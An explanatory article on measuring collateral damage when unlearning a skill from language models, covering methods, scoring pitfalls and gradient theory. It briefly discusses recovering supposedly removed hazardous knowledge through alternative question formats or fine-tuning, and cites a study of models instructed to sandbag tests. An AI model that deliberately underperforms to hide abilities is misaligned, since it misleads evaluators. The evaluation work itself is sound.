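# How to Test for Collateral Damage When Removing a Task from a Language Model

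## What it means to remove a task, and what can be damaged

Removing a task from a language model means changing a trained model so that it loses one ability and keeps the rest. Researchers usually call this unlearning. Because abilities overlap, a change aimed at one often weakens others.

Suppose a developer has a model that writes Python, writes code in other languages, does mathematics and holds a conversation, and wants to remove only the Python. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, ran a similar experiment on four open models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They tried to lower the score on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and then checked whether the models could still solve school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and answer exam questions from many academic subjects (MMLU). For most of the skills they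 tried to remove, their better method cut the target score by more than 80 percent of its original value and the other scores by less than 10 percent. But none of the benchmarks for kept abilities involved another programming language, so a model that had lost all of its coding ability could have passed.

In this example, the target task, the ability that someone is trying to remove, is Python programming. Evaluators compare each later score with the score of the original model, the model before the change, on the same task. *Multi-LCB* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems in twelve languages, reports that the unmodified Qwen3-8B solves 46.3 percent of them in Python, 39.7 percent in C++ and 20.5 percent in Rust. A score of 20 percent after the removal would mean almost no damage in Rust, but the loss of about half the model's ability in C++.

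Most removal methods need two sets of examples. Forget data are examples of the target task that the developer uses to remove it. Retain data are examples that protect the model's other abilities during the removal. For Python, the forget data could be exercises with solutions, and the model can generate the solutions itself. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used the model's own answers to MBPP prompts as forget data in one experiment. It used GSM8K training problems as retain data, then tested the model's mathematics on GSM8K test problems. This is a lenient test because the retain data protected the model's ability to solve the same kind of problem.

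A close task is one that the developer wants to keep and that shares content, form or component skills with the target. Writing Java is an obvious candidate. A distant task, such as chatting about a holiday, has little obvious connection to the target. Mathematics is harder to classify, because Li, Sun and Weng found neurons in one of their models that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. Collateral damage is the loss of any ability, close or distant, that the removal was meant to preserve.

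### How developers remove a task

Retraining from scratch without any Python usually costs too much, so developers alter the model they already have. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the forget data worse instead of better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon reduces general performance to zero and turns the output to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. This happens partly because gradient ascent pushes against an example just as strongly after the model has forgotten it. Their variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as the example becomes less likely under the model. Developers often add a second term to the training objective that rewards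 good predictions on the retain data.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), RMU pushes the representations of forget data towards a random direction and keeps those of retain data close to the original model's. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the Python code was. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls RMU one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

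Some researchers switch off neurons, the individual units within a layer. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) compared how strongly each neuron responds to forget data and to retain data, then set those that most favoured the forget data to zero, 2 percent at a time. In the largest model they pruned from OPT, a family of models from Meta, cutting accuracy on code by 80 percent also lowered accuracy on general text by about 20 percent. Li, Sun and Weng tried the same pruning to remove Python while keeping mathematics, and got nonsensical output after switching off as little as 0.01 percent of the neurons. One of their own methods shifts neuron values towards those typical of the kept skill. The other detects Python requests from the pattern they produce inside the model and replaces the answer with a fixed message, so the model keeps the ability and nothing is strictly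 removed.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-4 correction to it needs only 32,768. A developer can combine LoRA with gradient ascent or NPO. *UPCORE* (2025) describes unlearning with corrections of rank 1 and rank 4 in a single layer. Changing few numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, as the pruning result shows.

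### Why people do it

One reason to remove a task is to prevent misuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collects 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful to someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and uses the biological and cyber questions to test unlearning. A model trained to refuse such questions still has the knowledge, and anyone who gets past the refusal can use it. Commercial developers also worry about misuse. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that, while training its model Claude Opus 4.7, it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. But it is hard to keep one skill out of a generally capable model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published that July, the company deliberately avoided training the newer model on cyber tasks, but the model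 still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general.

Another reason is legal, since European and Californian privacy rules let people demand the deletion of their data, and copyright holders make similar demands about books and articles. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, adds a scientific reason, which is to learn what a model's behaviour depends on by removing something from it. This was partly Pochinkov and Schoots's aim. They found Python harder to separate from other code than code from general text. That kind of damage to neighbouring tasks is itself a result for a researcher who wants to know how a model is organised.

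### Removing a skill and removing facts

A legal demand usually concerns particular records or documents, so the evaluator's work is quite different. TOFU, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues tested NPO, contains biographies of 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. The evaluator can ask about every deleted author. The retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget data, also provides a clear standard of success. In TOFU, a version of this reference takes little compute to produce, because the model learns about the authors in a last round of training that the evaluator can repeat without the ones to be forgotten.

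Python has no such list. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026), which concerns models that imitate pupils with gaps in their schooling, draws the same contrast between a discrete set of facts and a family of skills used across many related questions. A model displays a skill on problems it has never seen, so the evaluator has to test it on such problems. A model that fails only the exercises in the forget data may have lost those exercises but kept the skill. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a model trained without permission on another model's worked mathematics. If the model refuses to answer those questions but still reasons better on other problems because it trained on them, its refusal is little evidence of removal.

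The standard of comparison also changes, and this matters more for collateral damage. Suppose training on Python made the original model better at Java. A model retrained without Python would then be worse at Java, and under the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, a correct deletion must reproduce that loss. But the developer in the example wants to keep Java, so for task removal the loss is collateral damage, and the edited model should be compared with the original model instead. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for deletion of specified data. The wider usage does cause the confusion they describe, but it is common, and Pochinkov and Schoots explicitly adopt it for removing a skill.

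Someone also has to decide where the skill ends. Explaining a Python error message might count as Python, and so might writing pseudocode that resembles it. Yoon and colleagues raise the same problem about bomb-making, where a developer could block only step-by-step instructions or much of chemistry as well. In practice, the choice of forget data sets this boundary, perhaps in the wrong place. Li, Sun and Weng concede that their methods can remove only what a dataset captures.

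### How the scores work

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. *Enemray* (2026), a paper about adapting a model to Hassaniya Arabic, describes typical scoring rules. On GSM8K, the model's final number must equal the reference answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a program extracts the letter that the model chose from up to ten options. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent accuracy on average, so a model that has lost a subject completely should score about 25 percent rather than zero on four-option questions.

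Evaluators test code by running it. Unit tests are small automatic checks that a piece of code returns the right output for given inputs, and the pass rate is the share of generated programs that satisfy all of them. This rate is usually called pass@1 when the model gets one attempt at each problem. *Enemray* uses pass@1 to score models on the 164 problems of the HumanEval benchmark. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove the programming language Perl. They had their models write four programs for each of 33 problems, because an edited model can keep producing plausible-looking code long after the code has stopped working.

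Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Say the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4: on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Now suppose that a removal lowers the third probability to 1/64 and leaves the others alone. The product becomes 1/512 and the perplexity 8. Pochinkov and Schoots report a doubling of just this size on general text in the largest OPT model, at the point where its perplexity on code had risen 64-fold.

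Papers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats. Proud and Fram allowed it to rise by less than 0.05 nats on general text, which means perplexity rose by less than about 5 percent.

Perplexity is easy to measure because nobody has to run or grade anything, but it is a poor substitute for a pass rate. One wrong token can break a program while barely changing its perplexity. Proud and Fram tracked the probability their models assigned to correct Perl solutions. When the average log-probability had fallen by about 0.25 nats, models edited with NPO had lost 8 to 15 percent of their original pass rate, while models edited with RepNoise, a method that pushes representations towards random noise, had lost 76 to 93 percent. The evaluation arithmetic differed somewhat between groups of runs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

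### What an evaluation has to find out

The developer with the Python model needs to know whether Python is gone, whether the close tasks are intact, and whether the distant tasks are intact. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. *UNBIND* (2026), on making models forget particular pieces of code, reports that several existing methods left models reproducing little of the target code but also caused substantial losses on independent programming tasks.

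Adding a broad benchmark can still miss collateral damage, because its average can hide large losses in individual subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues applied CUT, an early form of RMU, to the model Zephyr-7B, and its accuracy on their biosecurity questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, and its conversation rating from 7.33 to 7.20 out of 10. But within MMLU, accuracy on virology and computer security fell steeply.

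*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports separate scores for the target, for retained questions close to it in meaning, and for general ability, so losses outside the target are visible even when the target is a set of facts. When one method, GradDiff, removed knowledge of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.0 to 56.3, while its score on one group of related questions fell from 44 to 28.

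## Why a low score on the removed task proves little

A model that fails every Python test after a removal may have lost only Python. Or it may have lost the ability to write coherent text, or it may refuse anything that mentions Python or fail only on questions that look like the forget data. Its score on the target task is near zero in all of these cases, but the collateral damage ranges from none to almost total.

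| State of the model | Measurement that identifies it |
| --- | --- |
| Clean removal: Python is gone and everything else works | Target scores stay low in several formats and on new problems, and scores on kept tasks match the original model's |
| General breakdown: the model can no longer do much of anything | A kept task on which the model has to write out its answers |
| Refusal or empty output | The share of answers that are refusals or blanks, plus a test in which the model recognises the right answer instead of writing it |
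| Failure in one format only | The same content in other formats, with questions from outside the forget data |

A model can be in several of these states at once, so finding one explanation for a low score does not rule out the others.

### Breakdown in an arithmetic experiment

Breakdown is easy to see in an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The problems were simple equations and short stories about marbles or cookies, with operands up to 20 for the operations being removed and up to 50 for the others. Before the removal, the model solved 86.75 percent of the multiplication and division problems and 87.5 percent of the addition and subtraction problems.

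One of their methods was GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data. It minimises

*L*(retain) − *L*(forget),

where each *L* is the model's average prediction error on that set of examples. They ran it for at most ten steps at each of eight learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights.

| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | Multiplication and division (target), % | Addition and subtraction (kept), % |
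| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 86.75 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 83.75 | 91.25 |
| 7 | 83.25 | 90.75 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 81.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 74.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 74.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 18.25 |
| 30 | 28.0 | 80.25 |
| 40 | 17.75 | 79.0 |

Three runs ended with a target score of exactly zero, so the target score cannot be used to rank them. The model still solved 74.75 percent of the addition and subtraction problems at 10 × 10⁻⁶, but only 18.25 percent at 20 × 10⁻⁶, a loss of about four fifths of its original ability. A developer choosing by target score alone would prefer either of these runs to the one at 8 × 10⁻⁶, which had a target score of 1.5 percent but kept more addition and subtraction than both. That 1.5 percent is probably six correct answers out of 400, since every accuracy in the sweep is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points.

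The same problem arises with target scores above zero. MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on the forget data, also reached 1.5 percent on the target at one learning rate. But it left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 4.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for GradDiff.

The experiment has two gaps as a test of collateral damage. The retain data were addition and subtraction, which makes the test lenient. The sweep also has no score for English text, so the model in the run that fell to 18.25 percent might have lost only arithmetic or nearly everything.

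Damage is harder to notice in larger models. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, removed hazardous biology from Qwen2.5-14B with NPO and with RMU. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell to 36 percent with NPO and 32 percent with RMU. Accuracy on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, was 72 percent with NPO and 76 percent with RMU. From these scores alone, an evaluator would call the two models similar. But on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, the RMU model scored 90 percent and the NPO model scored zero.

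Multiple-choice scoring can miss this because it often compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. One letter always scores highest, even if the model would never write any of them. Fan and colleagues found that in a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO had reduced the probabilities of all four letters to similarly low levels. When asked to answer one of the questions freely, that model repeated a meaningless string. A kept task can reliably expose this kind of breakdown only if it requires the model to write.

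### Refusals

A model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it retains the answer, so evaluators cannot tell from a count of refusals and blanks what knowledge remains. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 questions in the test, such as one about the capital of Canada. They then used a much smaller model to generate possible answers and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models gave it the strongest Yes 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model.

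This would not have helped an attacker much, because over all 159 facts the small model's own majority answer was right slightly more often than the refusing models' choice (85.2 against 83.7 percent). But the evaluator wants to know whether the knowledge survived, and most of it seems to have.

Refusal can also push a score lower than a real removal would. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained reference model may still give partly correct or reasonable answers. It would then score above zero on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A model that refuses everything scores closer to zero and is less like the retrained model.

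### The same facts in another format

Proud and Fram also tried to remove geography facts with RMU, using 24 configurations on two Qwen3 models. They tested the resulting models in two ways. In completion ranking, the evaluator lists possible answers and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In Yes/No ranking, the evaluator asks about each possible answer separately and checks which one gets the highest probability of Yes.

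After the deepest edits, at layer 27, the true answer ranked first for only 47 to 60 percent of the facts under completion ranking, but for every fact under Yes/No ranking in all eight runs. An evaluator who used only completion ranking would have wrongly concluded that around half of the facts were gone. All 24 configurations also exceeded the limits that Proud and Fram had set for collateral damage, so these edits harmed other abilities without removing the facts.

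*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a simpler way to recover an answer. The paper tested a model that had supposedly forgotten an invented author's name and rarely gave the expected answer when asked for it. When the researchers supplied the answer sentence up to the name, the model usually filled in the right name. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording around the name.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, set out what to expect in each format. Their example is the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. A model that only hides this fact might answer "Berlin" to an open question, but say yes when asked whether he was born in Rantzau, and choose Rantzau from a list. A model that has lost the fact should say that it does not know, and should give the options on the list nearly equal probabilities. Sun and colleagues measure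 how equal they are with entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the options and *p* is the probability of each. With four equally likely options, *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the model gives one option 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, *H* is about 0.17.

High entropy is good evidence of removal only if the model otherwise works. In the NPO model that repeated a meaningless string, the four answer letters had also moved towards equally low values. Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to equalise the probabilities of multiple-choice options, so the model's high entropy on those questions is weaker evidence of removal than its refusals on open-ended ones.

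Even within multiple choice, the scoring rule can change the conclusion. An evaluator can take the model's answer to be either the option letter or the full option text to which it assigns the highest probability. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models to see whether the lost knowledge would return. Accuracy returned to the original model's level when answers were scored by letter, but it did not recover to a similar degree when they were scored by full text.

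*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests each target with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple choice, and questions that make the model spell its answer in unusual pieces. For Python, an evaluator could ask the model to write a function, finish a half-written one, predict what a program prints, and pick the working program out of four. A model might well lose the ability to write Python but keep the ability to read it. Whether that counts as a failed removal depends on how the developer defined the skill.

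### Questions the removal did not use

The test questions should also be new. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims, used the first as forget data, and tested on both. With GradDiff on the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, exact-match accuracy on computer science questions fell from 94.2 to 58.2 percent on the first set, but only from 89.2 to 88.2 percent on the second. The model had become worse at answering the questions in the forget data while keeping almost all of its knowledge of the claims.

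In some runs by Paul and colleagues, forgetting carried over to questions not used for unlearning, but the model also got worse at other tasks. When they applied NPO with a retain term to all the weights of a Llama model, accuracy on medical claims fell from 71.9 to 26.7 percent on the questions used for unlearning and from 56.5 to 15.4 percent on the others. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 64.8 to 47.3 percent, so the drop on the questions not used for unlearning may be partly due to general damage.

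### Hiding a task can look safer than removing it

A method that only hides the target will probably disturb less of everything else, so it can look better on both measures than a method that removes more. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with small models that had learned the birthplaces of invented people. He suppressed some of these facts by changing only the upper layers, so the lower layers still held them. These models gave the suppressed birthplaces about as rarely as a model that had never learned them, and their perplexity on general text increased little. On one of the two models he used, NPO and GradDiff applied to all layers mostly reached the same level of forgetting only after perplexity had risen by 23 to 40 percent.

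Two methods with equal target scores may not have removed equal amounts, and a comparison of their collateral damage can favour the method that removed less. Kaleem found an easily measured warning sign in the probability of the correct answer. On GPT-2 Small, a model that had never learned the birthplaces gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, or about 1 in 8,000. The suppressed models gave it −28 and −46, which is much lower than a lack of knowledge would explain. Some of the drop was general damage, because these models also gave lower probabilities to cities for people whom no model had learned about, but a clear gap remained after he subtracted this.

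The check needs a reference model retrained without the task, which a developer removing Python is unlikely to have. Even a perfect match with such a model would not show that the ability is gone. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained their arithmetic model to copy the outputs of one that had never seen multiplication or division, until the two behaved almost identically. When trained on examples of the missing operations, the copy still relearned them much faster than the model it had copied. A developer who fears that someone will retrain the model needs to test how quickly it relearns the task. For a study of collateral damage, testing the removed task with new questions and in several formats is a reasonable minimum.

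### Chance, and scores below it

A target score above zero doesn't necessarily mean the task survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On a test of 400 four-option questions, a model that guesses will score within about 4 percentage points of the expected 25 percent in 19 tests out of 20.

A model that has lost the knowledge can still score above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, because some correct answers can be picked out from the options alone. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed three models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or 31.8 percent of the set. Removing those leaves 868 questions that are harder to answer this way.

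A model that had lost its knowledge of biology but could still spot the longest option might therefore score about 42 percent. Li, Pan and colleagues reported a score of 29.3 percent after applying CUT to Zephyr-7B, which may be lower than the loss of biology knowledge alone would produce. The edit may also have harmed the model's general ability to take such tests. An evaluator can estimate the score to expect from the loss of biology knowledge alone by giving the original model the answer options without the questions.

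In an edited model, a score significantly below chance suggests that the removal suppressed the right answers without erasing the knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this reasoning from clinical tests for faked impairment. Someone who does not know the answers will score at chance, so someone who scores well below it must know the answers and be avoiding them.

A score below chance can have more ordinary explanations than suppression, and the evaluator should check those first. On a four-option test, a model that refuses 60 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest will score about 10 percent, so the evaluator should also compute accuracy on the answered questions alone. A model that always picks A will score badly on a test where A is seldom right, and shuffling the options corrects for that. A score at chance does not rule out suppression either. *Option-Order Randomisation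 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports on an earlier pilot in which small models instructed to do badly on purpose did not score significantly below chance in any of the 12 conditions.

### Using the target score for early screening

The target score takes little effort to measure and may be good enough for a first pass over dozens of candidate models. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) offers some support for this. It compared plain question accuracy with a finer measure of which concepts an unlearned model retains and found a strong correlation, although some models still handled particular concepts well even though their overall accuracy had fallen. A high target score is also strong evidence that the removal failed. A model that solves 83 percent of multiplication and division problems has not lost those operations, so the developer in the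 arithmetic experiment could discard the runs at 6 and 7 × 10⁻⁶ without testing anything else.

The target score is much less useful for choosing among the remaining candidates. If that developer kept the three runs with the lowest target scores, the shortlist would include the one that had lost most of its ability to add and subtract, and would leave out the one at 8 × 10⁻⁶. Testing each candidate on a hundred addition and subtraction problems would have prevented this with very little extra work. For a Python removal, a small sample of GSM8K could reveal a collapse like the NPO model's, but not whether the model can still write Java.

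## Why removing one task harms others

Removing Python can make a model worse at Java because the model uses many of the same weights for both languages. How much worse it gets depends on the direction in which the removal method moves those weights and how far it moves them. For gradient ascent, both effects are easy to calculate.

### One step of gradient ascent

The loss on a task is the model's average prediction error on it. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Changing the weights in proportion to these numbers raises the loss as steeply as possible. Gradient ascent does this, while ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

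Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the target task and *k* the gradient of the loss on a kept task. One step of gradient ascent with step size η adds η*g* to the weights. For a short step, a standard Taylor expansion gives the effect on the kept task:

change in kept loss ≈ η (*k* · *g*) + ½ η² (*g*ᵀ*Hg*),

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the kept task's loss.

The first-order term, η (*k* · *g*), is a slope multiplied by a distance. The dot product *k* · *g* is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the weight changes that damage Python also damage Java, and close to zero when the two tasks depend on the weights in unrelated ways. When it is negative, a small step that damages Python improves Java.

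The second-order term is half the squared step size times the curvature of the kept task's loss along the target gradient. Curvature measures how quickly the slope increases in that direction. A model that has learned Java well is near a minimum of the Java loss, where the slope is almost zero. The first-order term is therefore small, but a long step can still raise the loss through the second-order term.

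Suppose both gradients have length 1, the step size is 0.1 and the curvature is 8. The second-order term is then ½ × 0.01 × 8 = 0.04. If a close task's gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's, that task's loss rises by 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. For a distant task with a cosine of 0.05, the loss rises by 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.045, and almost nine tenths of that comes from curvature.

| Step size | Rise in loss, close task (cosine 0.6) | Rise in loss, distant task (cosine 0.05) |
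| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Removal harms the close task about seven times as much as the distant one at the smallest step, but less than twice as much at the largest. So tasks closely aligned with the target are at risk, and a large step can harm even those that are barely aligned with it. If these losses are in nats and the tolerance is 0.05, the limit that Proud and Fram set for general text, the distant task passes at a step size of 0.1 and fails at 0.2.

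A developer can reduce the first-order damage by choosing a better direction than the target gradient. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out the least damage to the retain data that any small update must cause if it raises the target loss by a required amount *Q*. When both gradients have length 1 and the update has length at most *R*, some first-order damage is unavoidable once the cosine exceeds

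√(1 − (*Q*/*R*)²).

With *R* = 0.1, plain gradient ascent raises the target loss by about 0.1. If the developer accepts a rise of 0.08 instead, the threshold is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the close task in the example could just avoid damage. If the developer wants the full 0.1, the threshold is zero, and any positive alignment causes damage. The calculation uses the average gradient over all the retain data, so an update could satisfy it and still make the model worse at Java.

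An update with no first-order effect on retain loss can still raise it through curvature. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) shows that the rise is at most the first-order term plus half the largest curvature times the squared length of the update. With a largest curvature of 8 and an update of length 0.1, the loss could rise by 0.04 even if the first-order term is zero. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) proves that when the first-order change cancels, the remaining change is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the damage to about a quarter.

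### What a single step leaves out

A real removal takes many steps, and the effect of curvature depends on the total distance the weights move. Ten steps of 0.01 in the same direction bring the weights to the same place as one step of 0.1, so the kept task's loss ends up the same. Each step also turns the kept task's gradient further towards the target's, which makes the next step more harmful. Small steps help if the developer stops earlier or uses retain data to make corrections between them. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines steps on the forget data with steps on the retain data, and makes the forget steps smaller because gradient ascent can make training unstable.

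The gradients and the curvature also change as the weights move, so extrapolating from the first step can be badly inaccurate. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues, raising the learning rate from 10 × 10⁻⁶ to 20 × 10⁻⁶ destroyed most of the model's ability to add and subtract, roughly as the formula would predict. But raising it to 30 × 10⁻⁶ left that ability largely intact, which the formula would not predict.

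Other removal methods, such as RMU and pruning, do not follow the target gradient, and many optimisers rescale it separately for each weight. The same expansion applies if η*g* is replaced with any other small change in the weights, but switching off whole neurons may be too large a change for the approximation to be useful. A rise in loss also predicts accuracy imperfectly, especially for code.

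### Damage gathers near the forget data

The formula does not tell an evaluator which tasks have aligned gradients. Part of the answer lies in the model's internal representations. In a single linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors: the representation entering the layer and an error signal, which describes how the layer's output should change. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

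(overlap of the representations) × (overlap of the error signals).

If two examples have representations at right angles in a given layer, a small gradient step on one has no first-order effect on the other through that layer. If their representations are similar, the effect can be large.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, followed this effect over many steps in linear regression, where they could solve the mathematics exactly. They deleted a single example by gradient ascent and calculated the extra squared error on a retained example, compared with a model retrained without the deleted one. For a large training set, it is approximately

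(*q* · *f*)² × *c* × σ²,

where *q* and *f* are the feature vectors of the retained and deleted examples and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. The factor *c* depends on the deleted example and on the size and number of steps, but is the same for every retained example. It grows because each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by a constant, and passes a share of that error, proportional to the overlap *q* · *f*, to the retained example.

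With feature vectors of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the error on the deleted example grows by 10 percent per step. After 20 steps, *c* is about 33. The extra error is then about 12 times the noise variance for a retained example with an overlap of 0.6, but only 0.08 times for one with an overlap of 0.05. After 40 steps, these extra errors are about 705 and 4.9 times the noise variance. The first is always 144 times the second, but by step 40 the second is also large.

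In this model, the ascent doesn't harm an example that has no overlap with the deleted one, however long it lasts. The warning about large steps therefore applies to a distant task only if that task depends on some of the weights that the removal changes. A task can depend on those weights even if its gradient is small. A retained example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, but its loss still rises because of the curvature term if its features overlap with the deleted example's.

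Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in image classifiers. When they removed the digit 9 from a model trained on handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9. In a larger experiment, they deleted 50 or 90 percent of the couch pictures used to train a network on 100 kinds of object. They compared the network's accuracy on the retained pictures with that of a retrained reference. Besides gradient ascent, they tried influence unlearning, which directly estimates how the weights would differ if the deleted pictures had never been in the training data.

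| Method and share of couches deleted | Change on all retained pictures (points) | Change on retained couches (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, 50% | −1.3 | −33.1 |
| Influence unlearning, 50% | −0.3 | −25.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 90% | −5.1 | −66.4 |
| Influence unlearning, 90% | −2.1 | −81.2 |

An evaluator who saw only the overall figures would probably prefer influence unlearning in both cases, even though it ruined recognition of the remaining couches in the 90 percent case. The damage was concentrated near the forget data but not confined there. In the 50 percent case, retained couches made up only about 0.5 percent of the retained pictures, since the dataset has 500 training pictures of each object, but they accounted for roughly one in eight of the extra errors under gradient ascent. The rest were on other objects.

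These comparisons use a retrained model as the reference instead of the original model. This probably makes little difference for the retained training pictures. Dolgova and Stich note that large image classifiers usually fit such pictures well both before and after retraining.

Testing on the retain data can miss this kind of damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed a method that gives the forget data random labels while continuing to train on all the retain data. In the idealised case, the model matches the retrained reference on every retained training example, but it can still be wrong on new examples that share features with the forget data. For the Python removal, good results on the Java exercises used as retain data would therefore be weak evidence that the model can solve new Java exercises.

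In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same locality in language models. They used RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget real people, such as Stephen King, but keep what it knows about related subjects. For each retain example, they measured how far its representation was from the forget data and how much the model's answer changed after unlearning. Answers to the closer examples changed more. They measured this change by word overlap with the original model's answer, so some changes may have been harmless rewording.

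Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, then repeated the training with the retain examples closest to the forget data appearing more often. The score on neighbouring questions rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 with GRPO, while the forgetting scores hardly changed. We would have little reason to expect such gains if the damage were spread evenly over the retain data.

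The improved PPO model still scored about 20 points below the original model's 87.6 on the neighbouring questions. MMLU accuracy was 63.3 percent before the removal and 63.5 percent after it, so that benchmark did not reflect the loss.

An evaluator can measure these distances before removing the task. Xu, Qu and colleagues tracked them during training on part of the benchmark and found that they changed by only 1.1 percent on average, leaving the ranking of examples almost the same. Dolgova and Stich suggest checking more directly by taking one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the model and seeing which retained examples get worse. This measures the combined effect of slope and curvature without calculating either. But closeness inside the model need not match closeness in topic, and questions with similar grammar can also be neighbours.

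### Why learning a new task can do most harm in the middle

So far, removing a task has most harmed the tasks closest to it. The pattern can differ in continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. Learning a new task often makes the model worse at earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and several studies have found this effect most severe when the old and new tasks are moderately similar.

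*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two results that seem to conflict. In the first, an image classifier learned to tell apart two objects, such as a ship and a truck, and then learned a second pair. It forgot the first pair less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, later training on another pair of objects made the classifier forget the original objects more than the animals.

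They attributed the difference to what the first task had taught the model. A model trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so it represents both second tasks in a fairly similar way to the first, and the less similar one does more harm. A model that has learned to separate animals from objects represents the two groups differently enough that training on objects mostly preserves its performance on animals. The similarity between tasks therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

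A simplified model by Ramasesh and colleagues shows why harm can peak in between. They froze everything except the network's last layer. The change in the answer to an old question is then a sum over the new training examples, with each contributing

(overlap with the old question) × (error on the new example).

Learning a new task disrupts an old one most when the two are moderately similar, because the tasks then share features and the model still has errors to correct. With no shared features, the overlap is zero and the old task is unaffected. Identical tasks overlap heavily, but the model already gives the right answers, so there is almost no error to correct. When Ramasesh and colleagues blended the pictures and labels of an old and a new task in varying proportions, the intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

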